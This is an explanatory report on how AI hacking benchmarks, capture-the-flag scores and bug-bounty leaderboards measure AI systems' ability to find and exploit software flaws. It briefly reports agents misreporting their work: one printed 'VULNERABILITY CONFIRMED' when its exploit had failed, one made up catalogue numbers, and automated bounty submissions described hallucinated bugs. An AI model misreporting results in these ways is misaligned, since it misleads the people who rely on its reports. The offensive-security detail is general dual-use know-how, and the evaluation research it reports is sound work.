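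### Changing one condition at a time

The most direct test for coverage is to vary the budget, as testers have done with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and ExploitGym, a benchmark for building exploits. Longer runs and more runs need separate tests, because three 20-minute runs use as much computing as a one-hour run but measure repetition rather than persistence. A score that keeps rising with the budget means the system was short of effort. If the score stays flat, the system may lack an idea, lack skill, or be repeating failed approaches, and testers can't tell which from the score.

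Hints can narrow this down. Liu and colleagues gave theirs at three levels:

| Level | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages contain flaws | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each flaw | Also specific weaknesses and other hints |

On the web applications, GPT-5.5's average run found 16.1 percent of the flaws with no hints and 33.0 percent with the most hints. Most of the six systems improved substantially once they knew which pages to attack, one by almost 22 percentage points. Knowing the type of flaw helped less, and less consistently. So much of the difficulty was in finding the right page, which depends on how much of the application a system explores. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the flaws two steps from the starting page but only 11 percent of those six steps away.

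GPT-5.5 missed two-thirds of the flaws even when it was given each one's location and type. A lack of ideas about what to look for can't explain those failures. Weak technical skill or the limit of 150 steps per run is a more likely cause.

The hints worked differently on the company networks, which contained 156 machines. A map helped several of the AI systems only a little, because they still had to work out which machines were vulnerable and how to get from one to the next. Hints about specific weaknesses helped more, and GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7 percent with no hints to 46.3 percent with the most hints.

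A hint also saves work, so a higher score doesn't prove that the system was missing an idea. A tester can check by measuring how many more attempts the system would need to match that score without the hint. If doubling the attempts is enough, the hint only saved effort. The hint probably supplied an idea the system would not have had if even a hundred times as many attempts fall short. The human expert's suggestion in Bajaj and colleagues' attack on Linux may have been such a hint.

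#### The phpIPAM test

The harness can matter as much as any hint. Eddie Zhang, of the security firm Project Black, compared several AI tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing the addresses on a network. PentesterLab reports that Semgrep, which scans code for suspicious patterns, missed the flaw, as did Strix, an autonomous agent, after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. The strongest commercial models found it only on some runs. Zhang then gave a model running on local hardware a much simpler harness that went through the program one file at a time, and the model found the flaw every time.

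An autonomous agent's chance of finding a flaw like this is its chance of looking in the right file multiplied by its chance of recognising the flaw there. Almost every model recognised the flaw when the review reached the right file, so the difficulty was reaching that file. Reading every file solves this without any ingenuity. A test of autonomous agents can therefore underestimate what the same models would find for someone who makes them read everything.

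The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the file-by-file review used 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix used. More tokens might have helped Strix, but they would not have guaranteed that it opened the right file. Zhang also knew which flaw to look for in the results, while someone reviewing an unfamiliar program would have to pick it out from the false alarms. The comparison also covered only one flaw, which was not very serious. The official record, MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), gives it a severity score of 2.3 out of 10 and lists the affected feature as off by default. However, Zhang's harness later found a previously unknown flaw in another program, myVesta, within eight hours.

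#### Swapping the model

To compare models, a tester has to keep the harness the same. Liu and colleagues ran three models from different companies in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. On the web applications, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 averaged 14.6 percent per run, while GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 8.2 percent each. A difference in harness can't explain this gap, although Claude Code may suit Anthropic's own models best. The comparison between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is less informative because GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, which could account for some of its lead.

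Even with a single harness, a better score could come from craft, recall or insight. Equal scores can also hide differences. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* compared a local model with a leading commercial one in a code-review system, and warned that "finding count parity is not capability parity". The local model was competitive at finding flaws but worse at planning the review and combining the results.

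#### Using new flaws

A model can't have memorised a flaw that became public only after the model's training data ended. Unpublished flaws are even better for testing, as long as nobody has discussed them publicly. Zhang's was one, and 18 of the 110 flaws in Liu and colleagues' web applications were zero-days when they were added to the collection. GPT-5.5 also found a zero-day that the testers had not known about in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

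But even when a flaw is too new to be in a model's training data, that data can include the program, its older flaws and the mistakes its programmers tend to make. The next model may also have trained on the flaw itself. And a new flaw can be a familiar kind of mistake, like the one in ComfyUI that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder.

### AnonVul and the names of programs

Another way to test for recall is to take a published flaw and hide which program it is in. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues released AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 real flaws disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026. All are business logic flaws, in which the code breaks one of the application's own rules. For example, ordinary users of Graylog, a program for managing computer logs, are supposed to create access tokens only for themselves. The vulnerable version checked whether a user was allowed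 to create tokens, but not whom the tokens were for, so a user with read-only access could get a token in an administrator's name. Because nothing crashes and the server replies as usual, the agent has to work out the rule before it can notice that the code breaks it.

Yang and colleagues removed each program's name, version number and other identifying details. They renamed Graylog "operations-console", for instance, and disguised the address of the token function and 13 other clues. They then replayed a working exploit to check that the flaw was still there. A hidden checker, rather than the agent, judged success by looking for the forbidden effect, such as a token in someone else's name. This was sensible because one agent wrote a proof that printed "VULNERABILITY CONFIRMED" even when the server's responses looked like failures.

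Six AI systems each attempted every flaw twice, once with access to only the running program and once with its source code as well. Each attempt could last up to 20 minutes and cost up to $5.

| Model | Harness | Running program only | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
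| GLM 5.2 | mini-swe-agent | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | mini-swe-agent | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | mini-swe-agent | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |

Together, the six systems solved 63 of the 132 flaws at least once. Access to source code helped all of them, but GPT-5.4 gained 13.6 percentage points and Kimi K2.6 only 2.3. The systems may therefore rank differently with source code than without it.

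#### What the names were worth

Yang and colleagues then took 20 of the flaws and restored the names and version numbers, without revealing the flaw or an exploit. Six systems with two kinds of access made 240 attempts under each condition. The systems succeeded 51 times with the names hidden (21.25 percent) and 98 times with the names visible (40.83 percent). Yang and colleagues deliberately chose a mix of flaws the systems had and hadn't solved, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark. But the rise is too large to be mostly luck. With the names visible, 64 failures became successes and 17 successes became failures, whereas chance alone should produce similar numbers of each.

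The effect varied a lot between programs. On Copyparty, a file server, successes rose from two of 12 attempts to all 12. On Gitea, which hosts software projects, the name misled Kimi K2.6. It remembered several old Gitea flaws and spent the whole run looking for them, but it was supposed to find a different flaw.

The whole rise can't be put down to remembered flaws. In 24 percent of the attempts with visible names, the agent mentioned knowing about specific vulnerabilities, and in 31 percent it mentioned prior knowledge of any kind, which could include how the program normally works. Agents may also use knowledge without mentioning it. Human experts rely on the same general familiarity with a product, and most would call it skill. Attackers also usually know what software they are attacking. The score with visible names is therefore a better guide to what a model could do to well-known programs,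 and the score with hidden names to what it could do to programs it has never seen, such as a company's private software.

In 35 percent of the 1,353 failed attempts in the main test, which hid the names, the agent never worked out who should be barred from doing what. With the names visible, this problem accounted for only 5 percent of failures. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of flaws, but an agent that knows a program would plausibly also know more about its rules. Sometimes the agents lacked something closer to an idea. In 12 attempts to find one flaw in Keycloak, a login system, agents repeatedly came across the facts they needed but never combined them into the one request that would have exposed the flaw.

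#### What a larger budget added

Finally, Yang and colleagues chose ten flaws that none of the six systems had solved, and allowed an hour and $50 for each attempt. They added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 160 planned attempts, eight succeeded, 131 failed, and the companies' safeguards blocked 21.

The larger budget explains at most three of the eight successes. The other five stayed within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5, so they came from trying again or from using a newer model. Four of the eight came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not in the main test.

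Some failures show effort without progress. GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 on one program, testing theories about password resets, login sessions and two-factor authentication, but never reached the real flaw. On another program, it tried 10,000 identification numbers one after another. Kimi K2.6 made 138 tool calls on a third, largely guessing at old flaws, and made up placeholder catalogue numbers for some of them.

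Yang and colleagues conclude that exploration alone doesn't resolve most failures. That is fair for single runs of up to an hour, but they hardly tested repetition. Including the main test, seven models with two kinds of access made about 26 attempts in total at each of the seven unsolved flaws. If every attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, all 26 would fail about a quarter of the time. Some of the seven flaws may therefore be more like system A's tasks than the ones that B can never solve.

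The experiment also doesn't show how the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, would have done, because it refused all 20 of its attempts. Those refusals make up 20 of the 21 attempts that safeguards blocked.

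## What do capture-the-flag scores measure?

Checking whether an attack had worked took some care in AnonVul. It is easy in a capture-the-flag task, because the designer has planted the flaw and a program only has to compare the text the player submits with the flag. The check takes little effort and its result is hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure how the player got the flag, so an elegant solution and a plodding one score the same.

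The player also knows that a solution exists and that nobody will raise an alarm, so it makes sense to keep trying even after fifty failures. An attacker who has failed that many times against a company's server has to consider that there may be nothing to find. Capture-the-flag tasks come close to the conditions Heelan described for search to work, since the player can explore freely and soon learns whether it has succeeded. A task can still depend on having the right idea, though.

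The exceptions are broken tasks. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, found problems affecting 6 percent of the tasks in existing benchmarks, and they could not get 17 tasks running even after repairs. They worked with three public collections that supply many of the published scores:

| Collection | Tasks | Where the tasks come from | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | picoCTF, a teaching site | High school |
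| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | CSAW contests, 2017–2023 | University |
| Cybench | 40 | Four contests, 2022–2024 | Professional |

### Human solve times

Cybench rates the difficulty of its tasks by how quickly the fastest people solved them in the original contests. These ratings don't predict very well how hard the tasks are for AI systems. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, found that some models did better on Cybench's hard tasks than on its medium ones.

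One likely reason is that solve times reflect both the length of a task and the need for an idea. Suppose the fastest team took four hours on each of two tasks, so both have the same difficulty rating. In the first, the team had to untangle a long program through routine steps. In the second, the solution was ten lines of code, but the team took most of that time to notice that an encryption scheme used the same secret number twice. An AI system that reads quickly might finish the first task in minutes. On the second, it might see the trick at once, perhaps because it remembers a similar task, or it might never see it.

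The fastest human time also depends on how many people tried, because it is the best result from all their attempts. The best of a thousand teams will usually beat the best of fifty, for much the same reason that an AI system does better with more attempts.

### When a bigger budget helps

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured how much AI systems gain from higher spending on Cybench. Each model had three runs at each of 39 Cybench tasks, and each run was limited to $2.10 and three submitted answers.

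| Model | Spending limit per run | Success rate | Average tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 144.7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 95.9 |

DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, came within eight percentage points of GPT-5.5 by making seven times as many tool calls (single commands or scripts). Most of the models found nearly all their solutions within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek was still finding new ones after 800. Based on the totals, an average run cost about 42 cents for DeepSeek and 36 cents for GPT-5.5.

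Kassianik and colleagues calculated the $0.80 row from the runs they had already recorded, counting a run as a failure if it had spent more than $0.80. The model and its ideas were therefore the same in both rows, so its ten-point drop measures what persistence had added beyond the first 80 cents. GPT-5.5 lost only 2.6 points under the same limit.

A limit in dollars can be misleading, though. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 lost 18.8 points, more than DeepSeek, although it averaged only about 24 tool calls per run. Its runs were short but expensive, so the limit cut them off early. Opus 4.8 therefore appears to depend more on persistence than DeepSeek when persistence is measured in dollars, but less when it is measured in tool calls.

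The study also can't show why GPT-5.5 needed so few calls. It may have chosen better approaches, packed more work into each script, or recalled solutions that contestants had published for Cybench's public tasks. Kassianik and colleagues found signs of recall in another part of their study, which asked models to investigate a simulated break-in using a public set of security logs. GPT-5.5 earned 81.0 percent of the points with the logs and 54.9 percent when given only the questions.

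A test by a network of government AI institutes seems at first to contradict the DeepSeek result. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran two openly available models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and InterCode-CTF, with ten attempts at each task. Model E used its entire allowance of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 percent of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the allowance to 5 million made almost no difference. Both models' scores had mostly levelled off before 1 million tokens.

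The run records show that Model E wasted tokens by repeating itself. In 55 percent of its runs, it wrote nearly the same reasoning at two consecutive steps, and in 29 percent it issued an identical command at least three times in a row. In one run, it repeatedly said it was giving up but did not stop. Model F wasted fewer tokens because it gave up in about 40 percent of its failed runs.

Making Model E less repetitive didn't help. Seah and colleagues raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On InterCode-CTF, Model E tried about 142 percent more distinct commands at the highest setting than at the lowest, but its average score was about 39 percent lower.

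Both budget results can be true because a longer run helps only if the model makes progress with the extra steps. DeepSeek was apparently still learning from its failures after a hundred commands, while Model E often repeated its failures. The tasks were also much harder for Model E, which succeeded on only about a tenth of its Cybench attempts. Seah and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for more capable models.

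Later evidence supports the warning. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten were still improving at the limit. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read, the harness replaced earlier steps with a summary, which probably helped the models use such large budgets. A score can therefore stop rising because of limits in the harness as well as in the model.

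On 39 of 79 InterCode-CTF tasks, Model E succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. For those tasks, starting a new attempt helped more than continuing a failed one.

### Training and repetition

Zhuo and colleagues give a small example of training and repetition each raising a score. They collected 6,188 accounts of how contestants had solved old challenges. Most of the original systems were no longer available to practise on, so the researchers had one language model play the hacker while another simulated the computer. The second model had access to the contestant's account and could give a hint when the first got stuck. They then trained several models on 9,464 of these simulated sessions.

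The results below are for a model with 14 billion parameters on NYU CTF Bench.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| After training | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Training raised the model's score on one attempt by 5.7 percentage points. A second attempt added 1.0 point before training and 1.9 points after it. If all the tasks had been equally hard for the trained model, a second attempt would have raised its score from 7.7 to 14.8 percent. The rise was much smaller, so the second attempt mostly solved tasks that the model could already solve fairly reliably.

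Training probably made the model more skilled. Zhuo and colleagues left out accounts from the contests in their benchmarks, so the sessions did not simply teach the model the answers. They report that trained models were better at reading messy output and at making progress without getting stuck. Getting stuck less also makes a model more persistent, so even this simple comparison does not completely separate training from effort. The trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tested, up to five, but that is too few to show whether the untrained model would eventually have caught up.

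### Flaws planted in real software

A small system built for a contest is much easier to search than a real program. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that ended in August 2025, also used planted flaws, but put them in real software. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. A system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing, instead of capturing a flag. DARPA, the defence research agency that ran the contest, reported in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43.

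Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later tested how many of the 63 planted flaws could be found without AI. They ran ordinary fuzzers, which feed programs random input, on the same software for up to six hours per entry point and found 34. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules.

The competitors' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models. Some flaws lay behind a check that random input would hardly ever pass, such as a requirement that the file be a valid PDF with a form inside it. A language model could read the code, work out how to pass the check, and write a suitable file. But 15 of the 22 were in challenges that showed the systems which code had just changed, which gave them a good idea where to look.

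This was skilled work, but it is weak evidence of insight. The organisers had modelled most of the planted flaws on old, published ones, writing new versions so that models could not simply remember the answers. Most of the flaws were therefore new instances of known kinds, and even a perfect score would not have shown that a system could come up with a new technique. The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

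Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the runner-up scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. The second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory and crashed, and after that it produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

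### Saturated tests and refusals

The older benchmarks are now too easy for the best models. *CT0* (2026) reports that the best Cybench scores rose from under 20 percent to above 80 percent in two years, on a set of 33 tasks with three attempts at each. GPT-5.5 solved 27 and a specialised model called alias3 solved 28, a difference too small to show which is better.

One response is to use Cybench's other format, which splits the 40 tasks into 171 guided subtasks. In *CT0*, each model got one attempt at each subtask with a small budget, and the strongest scored 56.1 percent, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But because the guidance breaks the problem into steps for the model, the format can measure skill at each step but provides even less evidence of whether the model could have thought of the steps itself.

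Refusals can give a capable model a low score. Kassianik and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure, so Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench after refusing all 117 runs before using any tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 runs and refused the other 106, for a score of 9.4 percent. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol scored 87.2 percent. The verification may not explain the whole rise, since the two sets of runs took place at different times and a smaller model in the same family did worse in the later set.

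The same arithmetic applies to GPT-5.5. It succeeded on 110 runs, and Kassianik and colleagues classified the remaining seven as refusals. Their detector relies partly on stock phrases of apology or inability, so it may have counted runs where the model gave up as refusals. If the labels are right, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time it didn't refuse, and a more capable model could score higher only by refusing less often.

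The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can score too high if it has trained on the test, and too low if the testers don't bring out its full ability. Both errors can affect scores on public capture-the-flag tasks, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

### Whether the scores separate coverage from insight

Readers can tell from a capture-the-flag score how much a system gained from effort if the testers also publish the system's budgets and the results of each run, as Kassianik and colleagues did. McFadyen and colleagues go further and split the progress from older to newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on all three, and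 the gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder tasks.

Reach is the closest of these to insight, because it shows which tasks have become possible. But a task can also become possible through better craft, or because the new model has trained on the solution. None of these tests records whether a successful run used an idea that was undocumented at the time. Successful runs on old contests usually don't, because contestants have already published the trick.

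A separate score for each kind of task would be more informative than a total. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reports that in live contests in mid-2026, the best agents still struggled with new mathematical cryptography, logic peculiar to one task, and flaws that depend on exact timing. The finding about cryptography may already be out of date, given Mythos's results against HAWK. A designer could still test insight fairly by inventing a trick, keeping it secret and building a task that can't be solved without it, though the test might stop being fair once a contestant published the solution.

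## What does a high rank on a bug-bounty leaderboard show?

In a bug bounty, a company lists the websites and software that outsiders may attack and asks them to report any vulnerabilities privately. Nobody has planted a flaw for them to find. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty Programs* describes this as a way for companies to draw on a worldwide community of experts. Someone checks whether each reported problem is real. Many companies pay for the reports they accept, but others run "vulnerability disclosure programs", which pay nothing.

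A bug-bounty leaderboard has some advantages over a contest as a test of AI hacking. The targets are real, the judges don't work for the AI's developer, and notes from old contests don't contain the answers. However, the people who search for flaws choose their own targets, and nobody records how many they tried before finding something.

### How HackerOne awards points

The platform HackerOne ranks hunters by "reputation" points. HackerOne's *Reputation* sets out the rules:

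| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Accepted (triaged or resolved) | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that was not yet public | usually +2 |
| Informative (noted, but needing no fix under the program's rules) | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty paid | +10 to +50 extra |

"Triaged" means the company has evaluated the report but hasn't yet fixed the flaw. The hunter gets the seven points at that stage but loses them if the company later closes the report as something other than resolved, or reopens the bug.

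The extra points for a bounty depend on how it compares with the average bounty in the same program. A bounty at least one standard deviation above the average earns 50 points, and a bounty more than one standard deviation below it earns 10. A $500 bounty from a company that usually pays $100 can therefore earn as many points as a $50,000 bounty from a company that usually pays $10,000.

According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the main ranking is based on total reputation, which rewards volume. One report can normally earn at most 57 points, 7 for acceptance and 50 for a large bounty. Nine accepted reports to programs that pay no bounties earn 63. A hunter with nine minor findings can therefore outrank one whose only report earned the largest bounty a company has ever paid.

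Hunters can also make many mistakes and still gain points. If companies close all of a hunter's rejected reports as not applicable, the hunter still gains points overall as long as more than five in twelve reports are accepted. Hunters lose no points for rejected reports that are closed as informative. However, HackerOne does restrict how many reports someone can submit after their reputation drops.

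Two averages correct for some of this. Signal is the average number of points per report, from −10 to 7, and Impact is the average number of points per bounty, from 0 to 50. In an example from HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, Alice and Bob both have 141 points, but Alice has a Signal of 4.6 to Bob's 2.09, and a higher Impact. HackerOne also has a separate 90-day ranking that multiplies a hunter's reputation by their percentiles on both measures, so no one can reach the top through volume alone. But even Signal is not a success rate per attempt, because it leaves out duplicates and reports marked "informative", and it can't include the websites where the hunter looked and found nothing.

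### XBOW reaches first place

XBOW is a startup whose AI system, also called XBOW, looks for flaws in websites. In June 2025 the company announced that the system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reports that by August the system had also taken first place worldwide for the second quarter.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the system got there. It could scan thousands of web applications at once, but HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets. The company therefore built software that scored websites on features such as login forms, the technology they used and how many pages the system could reach. It also grouped near-identical copies of a site so the system didn't search the same one repeatedly.

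The other important part was a set of automatic checkers, which XBOW calls validators. For example, cross-site scripting is a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a website visitor's browser. To test a suspected case, a validator opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, argued in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* that these checks should follow fixed rules because language models can't be trusted to confirm vulnerabilities. But according to XBOW's own account, some of its validators did use a language model.

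Good validators make searching on this scale practical by sparing people from sorting through a huge number of false findings. But they also bias the search toward certain kinds of flaws. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, pointed out in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that the flaws such systems find are relatively easy to test for and confirm with a program.

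XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and published the status of 1,044 of them:

| Status in June 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Companies had accepted 433 reports, or about 49 percent of those they had decided on. The same announcement says that program owners confirmed every submission as a real problem, which contradicts these figures. The company explained that many of the informative reports described real flaws that a program's rules excluded, such as flaws in another company's software.

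XBOW also reported severity ratings for the previous 90 days, which it said came from the program owners: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. About two-thirds of these 885 ratings were medium or low. The total is more than twice the number of XBOW reports that companies had ever accepted, so over half the ratings must be for reports that were still undecided, had been rejected or were duplicates.

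The flaws ranged from cross-site scripting to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the company's server. XBOW didn't publish a count for each type. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that there were "definitely a lot" of cross-site scripting flaws, and explained that they are very common. One was a zero-day (a previously unknown flaw) in GlobalProtect, which employees use to connect to their company's network remotely. It affected more than 2,000 machines, but it was a new instance of a known kind of flaw, not a new technique.

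#### How much people did

XBOW says its system needs "no human input". That is roughly true of the attack itself, but people helped before and after. Staff curated some of the program rules by hand, chose the system's targets, and reviewed every finding before submitting it, as HackerOne requires. Oege de Moor, the founder, told CyberScoop that if a task took more than 100 attempts, that was a sign engineers needed to improve the system.

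De Moor put the rate of false findings at 0 to 10 percent, depending on the type of flaw. The company didn't say how many findings its reviewers rejected, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the system would have been without that review. PentesterLab made a similar point about Joseph Thacker's bug-hunting agent, where most of the work went into things around the model, such as logging in, choosing targets and trying to disprove findings.

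### What the critics found

HackerOne could see the reports that XBOW had kept private, so its view is better informed than most. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He compared XBOW to hunters who make a living from many small bugs. Its score of about 17 reflected a focus on low- and medium-severity flaws. CyberScoop calls this a reputation score, but it is almost certainly Impact, since nobody could lead the ranking with 17 points in total. HackerOne gives 15 points for a bounty slightly below a program's average, so someone who mostly found a company's most valuable flaws would score higher than 17.

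Critics also objected that much of the work was for programs that paid nothing, and XBOW itself says that most of the 303 triaged reports went to such programs. They attract fewer skilled competitors, which leaves more easy flaws to find.

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion looked up two programs on XBOW's public profile. Walt Disney had accepted 22 of the 24 XBOW reports it had closed, and AT&T only 3 of 43. Another commenter noted that Disney doesn't pay, while AT&T pays up to $5,000. One would expect this pattern if XBOW did well mainly where it had little competition. But two programs are a very small sample, and other commenters pointed out that Disney's program covers far more websites and that AT&T's excludes more types of flaw.

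XBOW replied that its targets were a harder test than any laboratory could build. They ranged from the latest technology to 30-year-old systems, and Waisman called them "real, hardened targets". They were real and varied, but variety helps a system that relies on coverage, because searching more kinds of website makes it more likely that one of them contains an old mistake. And a website where a scanner can find a textbook flaw isn't hardened in the sense of having its known weaknesses fixed.

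Prins also argued that AI would struggle to find loopholes in business processes because this requires understanding what the application is for, but a later report weakens this criticism. In August 2026 another company, Shinobi (2026), announced that its AI system had reached first place on HackerOne's leaderboard for businesses. Of the 161 findings it listed, 62 let a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier, 17 were business logic flaws, and only six were cross-site scripting. Its staff also verified every finding by hand.

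### XBOW against five human testers

An earlier experiment gives a more direct comparison with people, although XBOW ran it. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (De Moor, 2024) describes 104 tasks that the company commissioned from security testing firms. Each was a realistic web application with a hidden flag. The tasks were original, so neither the AI nor the human testers could have memorised the solutions.

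Five professional testers had 40 hours to solve as many tasks as they could. The most experienced, Federico Muttis, solved 85 percent, and the next best solved 59 percent. XBOW also solved 85 percent, in 28 minutes. Together, the five testers solved 87.5 percent, about three more tasks than XBOW.

The difference in time is mostly evidence of coverage. If XBOW had worked through the 104 tasks one at a time in 28 minutes, it would have had 16 seconds for each, so it presumably worked on many at once. The people had an average of 23 minutes per task. Some may have run out of time rather than ideas, and might have scored higher with another week.

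On the hardest tasks, Muttis came first and XBOW second. De Moor attributed this to human creativity and an understanding of context. That is plausible, but the tasks covered well-known types of flaw, and twenty years of experience would also make someone better at using known techniques. XBOW's advantage shrank as tasks got harder, but the result doesn't show whether Muttis won through creativity or through skill with known techniques.

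### Pricing the work

A leaderboard gives credit only for finding flaws, but a company also has to confirm and fix them. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested these jobs separately, using rebuilt versions of 25 real software systems. The systems contained 40 flaws that had earned hunters bounties of $10 to $30,485.

In the first job, Detect, an AI agent had to find a flaw and write an exploit for it without being told what to look for. In one system, a platform called Lunary, any user could delete someone else's project because the code never checked who owned it. The checker ran the agent's exploit on the flawed version and then on repaired versions. If the exploit deleted the project before the repair but not after it, the agent had found that flaw. In the second job, Exploit, the agent received a full description of the flaw and had to attack it. In the third, Patch, it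 had to repair the code without breaking anything else.

Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. The best results were:

| Job | Best agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | OpenAI's o3 in Codex | 12.5% |
| Exploit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the testers' harness | 67.5% |
| Patch | o3 and o4-mini in Codex | 90% |

These models are from early 2025, and current ones would do much better, but the gap between the tasks is still informative. One agent could repair nine in ten flaws when told about them but could find only one in eight by itself. A single score for "security skill" would have hidden that difference.

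The flaws also differed in price. Three agents found two flaws each, but one agent's pair was worth $1,025, another's $1,350 and the third's $2,400. The eight agents found $9,700 worth of flaws in total, so none of them can have found the $30,485 flaw.

When the agents were told which type of weakness to look for, the total rose to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues compare this hint to extra computing, because the standard catalogue contains fewer than 1,000 types of weakness and someone without the hint could run the agent once for each. Doing so could cost up to 1,000 times as much and would produce far more false findings to check.

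#### What the price measures

Companies pay hunters mainly for what a flaw could do to the business, not for how cleverly they found it. The amount also depends on the company's budget and on how easily it could get the same report from someone else.

Two equally ingenious hunters could earn very different amounts because they searched programs with different budgets. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that hunters on HackerOne earned $81 million in a year from more than 1,950 programs, and that ten of those programs paid $21.6 million of it. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's bounties didn't cover the cost of running it. A ranking by money, such as Google's *0x0A Leaderboard*, would have discouraged searching unpaid programs, but it would still have measured the choice of targets as well as skill.

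Scarcity is starting to matter more in setting bounties. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins advised companies to review their bounties as AI systems got better at finding low- and medium-severity flaws, so that they would keep paying for what they cared about most. If companies follow this advice, an easily found flaw will earn less even though it is just as harmful. BountyBench's prices can't reflect this change because they are fixed at what companies paid when the flaws were harder to find.

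A high bounty can still be indirect evidence that finding the bug took insight. If a company has offered $30,000 for years and many skilled people have looked, ordinary searching would probably have found any obvious bugs. But nobody may have checked the right page, as in the phpIPAM test, where the difficulty was reaching the right file.

### Too many reports

During 2026 several bounty programs changed their rules because AI had made reports so easy to submit. The open-source project curl (2026), whose software transfers data over the internet, stopped paying for reports at the end of January. It briefly moved its security reports to GitHub, decided that this was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne in March, but did not resume payments.

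In July, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private program (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). It complained of a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact, including attacks that worked only in theory. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software, explaining that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had warned of hallucinated bugs in March (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*), and it promised an update for early 2027.

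HackerOne gave a different reason for pausing the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in widely used software since 2012. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said AI was increasing "both coverage and speed", which had upset the balance between finding flaws and the ability to fix them. The fund had spent 80 percent of its money on discoveries and 20 percent on repairs. The pause also stopped payments for flaws in Node.js, a popular system for running web servers, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

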